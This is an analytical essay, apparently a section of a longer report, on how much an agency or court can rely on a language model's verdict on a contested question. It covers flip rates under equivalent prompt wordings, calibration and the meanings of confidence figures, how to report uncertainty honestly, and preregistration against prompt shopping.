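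Article 15 does not apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and August 2028 for those under Annex I, which concerns AI built into regulated products. Annex III includes hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, as well as systems intended to help judges interpret the law and apply it to facts. A general chatbot that an official opens in a browser may fall outside Annex III, because the classification depends largely on the provider's intended purpose.

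The delay was partly meant to give companies access to technical standards before the duties begin, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Experts are still writing these standards, which could specify how to test whether a system answers consistently when a question is reworded.

### Five hundred verdicts that turn on phrasing

Suppose an agency uses a model to decide whether each of 10,000 grants relates to DEI. It classifies them all at temperature zero with one prompt wording, then again with an equivalent wording, and 5% of the verdicts change. If repeating the first wording would have changed almost none of them, the verdicts on about 500 grants depended on the wording.

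Whether 500 flipped verdicts are too many depends on what the agency does next. If 250 flipped in each direction, both wordings give the same total, so the flips don't matter to an agency that only wants to know how many of its grants relate to DEI. But if the agency cancels every grant that gets a "yes", the wording determines which 250 of those 500 projects lose their money.

The average can also badly understate the flip rate among the grants that people would dispute. Suppose 9,000 of the grants are clear cases with a flip rate of 1%. They account for 90 of the 500 flips, so the 1,000 disputed grants account for the other 410, a rate of 41% compared with 5% for the whole set.

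The common research standard of 0.8 for chance-corrected agreement may not suit an agency that decides individual applications. The standard comes from studies that label many texts to reach a general conclusion, where a few scattered disagreements do little harm. When an agency uses the labels to decide applications, each disagreement can matter to an applicant.

The same score can also mean different things for the people affected. With two possible verdicts, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.8 means that disagreement is a fifth of what chance would produce. If the model answers "yes" in a share p of cases under both wordings, then

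share of verdicts that flip = 0.2 × 2p(1 − p)

| Share of grants that get a "yes" | Flips in 10,000 grants | Share of "yes" verdicts that the other wording would reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 5% | 190 | 19% |

The second row has about a fifth as many flips as the first, but a grant that gets a "yes" there is almost twice as likely to get a "no" under the other wording.

### Matching stability to the stakes

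A better starting point than a fixed score is the harm that an unlucky wording can do. Let d be the chance that an equivalent wording would have given the other verdict, and L the harm if the final decision goes the wrong way. Let w be the chance that the model's output determines the final decision, and u the share of the harm that appeals and corrections undo on average. The expected harm from phrasing is then roughly

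d × w × (1 − u) × L

If having a person decide the case costs K, that is worth paying for once the expected harm exceeds K. The highest tolerable flip rate is therefore

d = K / (w × (1 − u) × L)

The table uses invented figures, with a review costing $40 and a wrong decision costing $10,000:

| Role of the model's verdict | w | u | Highest tolerable flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead for an investigator to follow up | 5% | 50% | 16% |
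| Second opinion | 20% | 50% | 4% |
| Sole ground, with an appeal | 100% | 50% | 0.8% |
| Sole ground, with no appeal | 100% | 0% | 0.4% |

A verdict that is the sole ground for a final decision has to be 40 times as stable as one that serves as a lead. The formula is crude because it assumes that a human reviewer would remove the arbitrariness, and that wrongly refusing an applicant is as bad as wrongly paying one. It also assigns a monetary value to harms, such as losing a home, that money may not compensate for.

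The figure for w depends on how officials use the verdict, whatever the agency calls it. If they nearly always adopt a verdict labelled a "second opinion", it is close to being the sole ground for the decision. An agency can estimate the verdict's influence by having some officials decide a sample of cases without seeing it and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who saw it.

For an appeal to undo harm, applicants need to know that a model was involved, see the exact prompt and have a chance to test other wordings. Delay also limits what an appeal can repair. Judge McMahon ruled on the humanities grants about 13 months after the government cancelled them, and a project that has lost its staff by then does not recover when the agency withdraws the cancellation letter.

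The strictest requirement in the table is very hard to verify. To rule out a flip rate above 0.4% with 95% confidence, an agency would need about 750 independent comparisons without a single flip. It could get these by testing 750 routine cases under two wordings each, but for one contested case it would need hundreds of wordings of the same question. In practice, the agency can't show that a single contested verdict is stable enough to be the sole ground for a serious, irreversible decision.

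### The comparison with people

People may not meet these standards either. Arbel and Hoffman argue that language models are "good enough" for many cases in which courts now use more expensive methods. On this view, it is fair to compare models with the judges, dictionaries and delays that people actually face. Waiting two years for a decision on benefits also harms a person, and cheaper decisions could shorten the wait.

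The alternatives to language models can be weak. People often change their answers about borderline categories when asked again. Grimmelmann and colleagues also cite surveys by the law professor Kevin Tobia, in which judges who used neither dictionaries nor corpus linguistics (the study of word use in large collections of text) came closer to ordinary people's understanding than judges who relied on those tools. Grimmelmann and colleagues accept that language models could plausibly do better than both tools.

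Suppose that two randomly chosen officials would disagree about 12% of the 10,000 grants, while two wordings of the prompt disagree about 5%. Replacing the officials with the model would cut the number of grants whose outcome depends on luck from 1,200 to 500. Someone who objects to the model on these grounds should also explain why the officials' higher number is acceptable. But the comparison is fair only if both figures come from the same cases and the officials work as they normally do, with written guidance and colleagues to consult.

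### Arbitrariness at scale

The effect of arbitrary decisions depends on how they are spread across people as well as how many there are, so a lower flip rate isn't enough on its own. Suppose three agencies each refuse 5% of the same 10,000 applicants for arbitrary reasons. If those reasons are independent, the chance that all three arbitrarily refuse a given person is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, so about one applicant is refused everywhere. If the agencies all use the same model, prompt and application form, each still makes 500 arbitrary refusals, but they refuse the same 500 people, who then have no other agency to turn to.

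Real officials are not fully independent, since they share training and prejudices. A shared prompt also has an advantage over separate officials, because an agency that finds a fault in the prompt can correct it and rerun every case.

The same centralisation gives power to whoever writes the prompt. An official who wants stricter decisions from hundreds of colleagues has to persuade them or issue an instruction they may question, but the author of a prompt can change every verdict at once by adding two words, such as Fox's "at all". A low average flip rate gives no protection against prompt shopping, because the author needs to find only one wording that produces the desired verdict. Better safeguards are to fix the wording before anyone sees the cases, publish it, and let the people affected test alternatives.

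Officials also have a duty to treat like cases alike, and they can breach it even when each decision is defensible on its own. Suppose two colleges apply for money to run identical nursing programmes, and the offices handling the applications phrase the question to the AI model differently. If one programme gets a "yes" and the other a "no", the only explanation for the difference is the wording.

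A fixed template removes that difference, but applicants still describe themselves in different words. Retelling moral dilemmas changed about a quarter of verdicts, so two colleges with the same programme could get different results under the same template. Applicants who can afford a skilled writer may have an advantage. An agency can test for this by rewriting a sample of applications without changing the facts and running both versions through the model.

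A rule must be relevant to the dispute as well as applied equally to everyone. Grimmelmann and colleagues imagine a court that always reads a text in favour of the party with the longer name. Its decisions would be easy to reach and perfectly predictable, but unrelated to the dispute.

### Whether to delegate a contested question at all

A more basic objection is that nobody should delegate a contested question to a model, however stable its answer. If competent people who know the facts disagree, someone has to choose between defensible answers. Making that choice for other people requires authority. A model has no such authority, and answering consistently does not give it any.

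The treatment of judges who toss coins supports this objection. Grimmelmann and colleagues list several whom American authorities sanctioned for doing so, including one in Michigan who used a coin to decide which parent would have custody of a child at Christmas. A fair coin favours neither parent, and their claims may have been about equally strong, but the sanction suggests that they were still entitled to a judge's own decision. Grimmelmann and colleagues add that a written opinion is partly evidence that a judge worked through the case competently and in good faith. A model can produce equally persuasive text without that work.

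But societies do accept some procedures that give no reasons. Schools allocate places by lottery, and juries decide contested questions without explaining themselves. The law professor Adam Samaha argues that random choice would be better in at least a few legal cases, partly for reasons of equality. These procedures get their authority from rules that people set in advance, and a legislature could in principle give a model's verdict the same authority.

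Parties to a contract could also agree to let a model settle their disputes. Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that small details of the prompt affect the result so much that the parties would have to negotiate the details too, and might as well negotiate the dispute itself. This argument weakens as models become less sensitive to wording. The objection to delegation is therefore strongest when a government imposes the model's verdict on someone who never agreed to it and gives no other reason for the decision.

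A stable verdict matters much less when a person makes the decision. Some people toss a coin to find out which result they hope for, and the coin doesn't need to be fair for that. An official can likewise ask a model for the best arguments on each side without needing its verdict to be stable, provided the official judges the arguments and doesn't assume that the more persuasive text supports the right answer.

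A verdict that changes with the wording can also help the official. If the nursing grant gets a "yes" under "relates to" and a "no" under "about", the agency may need to decide, before anyone classifies more grants, how close the connection must be.

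## How to report the uncertainty honestly

People who rely on a model's verdict usually have to tell someone else, such as an applicant or a judge, how uncertain it is. A single percentage does this poorly because a figure like "64%" can mean four different things.

### Four meanings of a percentage

Suppose that an analyst asks a model 100 times, in several wordings, whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. These invented figures could all come from that test:

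| Figure | Example | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 64 of 100 runs returned "yes" | How often the model gave this verdict under these prompts and settings |
| Token probability | 0.91 for "yes" in one run | How likely the software was to pick that token at that point in that reply |
| Stated confidence | "I am 85% confident" | Text that the model generated when the analyst asked how sure it was |
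| Probability of being correct | Unknown | How likely it is that the job really is landscaping |

Most readers would take "64% confident" to mean the probability of being correct. The other three figures describe the model's output, and nobody can read them as the chance of being right without calibration, which means comparing such figures with known outcomes. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance. Researchers often summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error (ECE), after sorting cases into groups with similar confidence:

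ECE = sum over groups of (share of all cases in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

The share of runs that agree on an answer can be a badly calibrated measure of confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs by 53 participants in a graduate course, who drew 50 answers to each of many hard science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. The figure was 28% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step. Newer models know more science, but an exploratory check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, also found overconfidence.

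Another problem with token probability is that researchers calculate it in two ways. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.32, "no" has 0.18, and other tokens share the rest. The probability of "yes" is 32% if all tokens are counted, but 64% if only the two verdicts are. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared the two methods on small open-weight models. The choice of method changed the calibration error by 0.149 on average, and in one case from 0.891 to 0.066.

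On a hard exam with ten options per question, five of the same models answered 16% to 29% of questions correctly, but the average confidence they stated in words was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. On easier tasks, stated confidence was often at least as well calibrated as token probability. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, also found them overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. A stated confidence of 85% therefore needs a different correction for each model and kind of question.

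### Whether confidence warns of an unstable verdict

Stated confidence might still be useful if it fell when a verdict was likely to change. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), researchers challenged models' answers to questions about space and physics. Many answers changed, but no model's average stated confidence moved by more than 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1. A user who looked only at the confidence would not have known that answers had changed.

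*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) measured confidence from the models' probabilities rather than their words. In random pairs of one answer that flipped under pressure and one that did not, the flipped answer had started with the lower confidence only about 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. But both experiments pushed the models towards particular answers, so neutral rewording might give different results.

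*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a much stronger link in specialised decision models used as judges. Across about 100,000 altered prompts, each additional 0.1 in a judge's lead for its chosen answer roughly halved the odds of a flip. At that rate, if verdicts with almost no lead flip half the time, those with a lead of 0.3 flip about 9% of the time. A numerical score can therefore help identify verdicts that are likely to flip, but someone has to test this for the specific model and kind of prompt change.

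Stated confidence stays fairly steady when the request for it changes. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence in two equivalent ways and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an average of 0.91. But a correlation would be perfect even if one wording added ten points to every score. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the request for confidence, which moved 4.0% to 9.1% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. An agency that sent every case below 80% confidence to a person could treat up to one case in 11 differently because of how it asked for confidence.

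Steady confidence also doesn't show that a verdict is stable, because a model could state 95% for "yes" under one wording and 95% for "no" under another. A confident tone is no more reliable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling the posts in the third person flipped more verdicts than their other edits did, and it also made the explanations more assertive.

Arbel and Hoffman argue that lawyers can measure a model's uncertainty and use it to decide when to be sceptical. They concede that more work is needed, because the two measures of confidence in Choi's study of contract disputes gave sharply different results. Anyone who reports a confidence figure should at least name the measure used.

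### Calibration when people disagree

Measuring calibration means comparing a model's confidence with outcomes, and a contested question has no agreed outcome. Researchers often use the majority view of human annotators instead, which can hide overconfidence. Suppose people split 60 to 40 in favour of "yes" on each of 100 cases. The majority label is "yes" every time, so a model that answers "yes" with 100% confidence looks perfectly calibrated, even though a randomly chosen person would disagree with it 40% of the time.

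In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem on simulated data that included a group of cases split 70 to 30. They corrected a classifier's confidence in the usual way, by choosing the temperature that best fitted the majority labels. This reduced the calibration error measured against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but increased the error measured against labels drawn in proportion to the split from 6.26% to 9.64%.

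A measurable substitute for the probability of being correct is the share of people who would say "yes". Let q be that share and s the model's prediction of it. If the analyst asks one randomly chosen person and counts "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the expected squared error of the prediction is

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model can't affect q(1 − q), so it gets the lowest average error by predicting q exactly. This also means a calibration test doesn't need a large survey on every case. Tao and colleagues found that corrections based on one person's label per case worked as well as those based on the full split. An agency could take several hundred grants and ask one randomly chosen person about each. To learn the public's view of a single case, such as the trampoline, it would still have to ask many people.

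It is less certain how well models predict these shares. Ni and colleagues found that asking a model directly for the share worked better than sampling its answers and counting them. But in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), all four models' label distributions differed most from people's on the texts people disagreed about most, which are the texts that matter here. Training on the full spread of annotators' labels may help. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a model trained this way on cyberbullying data matched annotators' disagreements more closely than one that was trained on single labels and had its confidence corrected afterwards. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that people tended to agree more where a model concentrated its probability on one label, but the strength of this link varied by model and dataset.

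A predicted share suits questions about ordinary meaning, where the court wants to know how the public uses a word. It should also account for people who are undecided. The insurance survey that Purushothama and colleagues used let people answer "can't decide", and a forecast of only the yes answers would leave that response out.

### How readers respond to reported uncertainty

People tend to think models are more accurate than they are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants could not judge from models' standard explanations how likely the answers were to be right.

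Adding a number doesn't necessarily fix this. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people accepted advice more often when it came with a high confidence score, but their decisions did not improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. It also reviews work in which hedged language made people less confident and less willing to accept the advice, but no more accurate. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) summarises more encouraging results. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" prompted users to check the answer themselves, and uncertainty expressed in the first person reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions.

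The certainty an AI reports also affects readers' confidence in their own decisions. About 200 participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) rated that confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI displayed high certainty and 5.6 when it displayed low certainty. The difference is small, but an official who reads "95%" may feel surer of a decision that the figure does little to support. High confidence can also lead readers to reject an AI's judgment. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judging whether statements were truthful wrongly rejected an AI's confident accusations of lying.

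Another approach is to show readers the variation. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), participants saw ten replies to one prompt and compared them. One took similar replies as a sign of reliability, which is unsafe because every run can repeat the same mistake. Another thought differing replies showed how much the model knew. A table of verdicts therefore needs a sentence explaining what the split means.

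There is little evidence about how judges respond to AI advice. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews research on AI in pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions and finds substantial gaps. The effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far have been modest at most. Much of that research concerns automated risk scores, which are a different kind of evidence from a chatbot's answer about what a word means.

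### What a report should contain

A reader should be able to repeat the test and see which choices might have changed the result.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact name and version, and whether the analyst used a chatbot website, a programming interface or a local copy |
| Date | When each run took place |
| Prompts | The full text, including any system prompt, the case description and the answer options |
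| Settings | Temperature, seed, reasoning effort, web search and memory of past conversations |
| Amount of testing | Number of wordings, runs of each wording and orders of the options |
| Choice of wordings | Who wrote them, who checked that they were equivalent, and whether those people had seen any verdicts |
| Discarded prompts | Every other prompt tried, the verdicts it produced and the reason for dropping it |
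| Verdicts | Counts for each wording, and the rule for turning replies into verdicts |
| Missing verdicts | Refusals and unreadable replies, counted separately for each wording |
| Limits | What the analyst did not test, such as other models, fuller facts or agreement with people |

Most of these items also appear in *GUIDE-LLM*, a checklist for behavioural and social scientists that Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published in 2026. It warns against labels as vague as "ChatGPT" and covers whether researchers changed their prompts after seeing results. It has no item for how verdicts split under each wording, which is essential to report for a contested question. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires researchers who study commercial chatbots to report the model's name, its version and the date, even if they can't see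 every setting.

Averages can hide unreadable replies as well as split verdicts. Karmakar and Chatterjee could extract a confidence figure from only 0.2% of one Mistral model's replies to one paraphrase of a sentiment-task prompt. Averaging over all the wordings would have put that share at 60% to 70%.

### Fixing the prompts in advance

Readers have to trust the analyst to list every discarded prompt. Preregistration gives them some protection. Before running the test, the analyst deposits the prompts, settings and scoring rules with a service that records the date. If the analyst later switches to a more convenient wording, readers can see that the report differs from the plan.

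In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to label texts for 37 social science tasks and tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. A researcher could have produced a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed by choosing among the models and a few prompt paraphrases. They recommend registering the configuration in advance and reporting every combination tested.

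Ordinary preregistration relies on the data not existing yet, but anyone can query a released model before registering. A lawyer could privately try 50 wordings of the trampoline question, register the one that worked, and then run it again as the official test. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the prompts along with a list of eligible future models, then using the first of those to come out, so that nobody can tune the prompts on that model beforehand.

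They tried this with 11 configurations on 20 models. One task was to detect AI-written peer reviews in a set from 2020 that they presumed was all written by people. The other was to say which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories, where the later day should have fewer about half the time. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, the effect failed to carry over to the next model in 17 of 23 cases on the reviews and 32 of 44 on the diaries.

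Chance may explain much of the diary result. Thomas and colleagues counted an effect as false when the model picked the later day in at least 53% of 100 pairs. A model choosing at random would reach 53% in about 31% of tests, so about 69% of such effects would fail to reappear on the next model by chance alone, close to the 73% observed. The protocol is still useful because prompt shopping exploits lucky results, among other things. A prompt that strongly favours one answer, such as one containing Fox's "at all", might well favour the same answer on other models.

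The average wait for a new eligible model in the study would have been about two weeks, and many court cases could wait that long. An agency that must use one particular model can instead register its template before any applications arrive. In an existing dispute, each side could write some of the wordings, and both could agree to report them all.

### One result, reported in two ways

Both of these reports describe the same invented test. The misleading one reads:

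> We asked a leading AI whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. The AI found with 64% confidence that it is.

An honest one would read:

> On 1 December 2026 we asked Model M, version 3.2, whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. The share of "yes" replies ranged from 15% to 95% depending on the wording, so we do not treat the result as evidence for either answer. We ran five wordings 20 times each through the API at a temperature of 1, starting a new conversation each time, without web search or memory. We listed "yes" first in half of the runs. Three reviewers judged the wordings equivalent, and we registered the wordings before the runs. In an earlier trial, a sixth wording, "Is an in-ground trampoline a landscaping feature?", returned "yes" ten times out of ten. We dropped it because it is about the trampoline rather than the work of installing it.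 We did not test other models, add details of the job or survey the public. We attach the full prompts and replies.

| Wording | Yes | No | Refused | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is installing an in-ground trampoline landscaping? | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does installing an in-ground trampoline count as landscaping? | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Would you call installing an in-ground trampoline landscaping? | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
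| Is installing an in-ground trampoline a form of landscaping? | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Does "landscaping" include installing an in-ground trampoline? | 3 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 64 | 32 | 3 | 1 |

"Answered" is more accurate than "found," which suggests that the model discovered a fact about landscaping. "64% confidence" presents the share of runs that answered "yes" as the probability that "yes" is correct. The share is also incomplete without the information that four runs produced no verdict and that "yes" made up 67% of the verdicts given.

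More importantly, 64% doesn't describe any of the five wordings. A reader would think the model leaned mildly towards "yes", when it strongly favoured "yes" under some wordings and "no" under another. An analyst who used only the first wording could have reported "95% confidence". Adding a nine-point margin of error would not help, because that calculation treats the 100 runs as independent.

Giving the model's version, date and settings, rather than calling it "a leading AI", lets an opponent check the result for as long as the model is available. The discarded wording favoured "yes" every time, so reporting it lets readers decide whether dropping it was fair. The list of what was not tested keeps them from assuming that other models, or the public, would agree.

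### When the model gives no usable answer

Sometimes the analyst should report that the test produced nothing a decision-maker can use. Analysts should set the conditions for this in advance, or they will be tempted to apply them only to unwelcome results. Reasonable conditions are that equivalent wordings favour different verdicts, that the model gets clear cases wrong, or that too many replies contain no verdict. Thomas and colleagues rerun each invalid reply once and discard a model if more than half of its replies are invalid. A stricter limit may be better when a single case is at stake.

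A short form is enough:

> We asked [model and version] on [date] whether [case] is [category], using [number] wordings and [number] runs of each. The test gave no usable answer because [reason]. We attach the verdicts for each wording, along with any refusals and unreadable replies. The decision-maker should decide without relying on this test.

The trampoline result above meets the first condition, so the analyst could have used this form. But if a model's reply is "it depends" in nearly every run under every wording, the answer is stable, and the analyst should report it as stable, along with any factors given in the replies.

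The form should go to the decision-maker without a "best guess" attached. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could consult an AI almost stopped declining to answer difficult questions, though they were still allowed to. The effect also appeared in an experiment where all the AI's answers were wrong. An official who receives a tentative "yes" may find it similarly hard to leave the question open.
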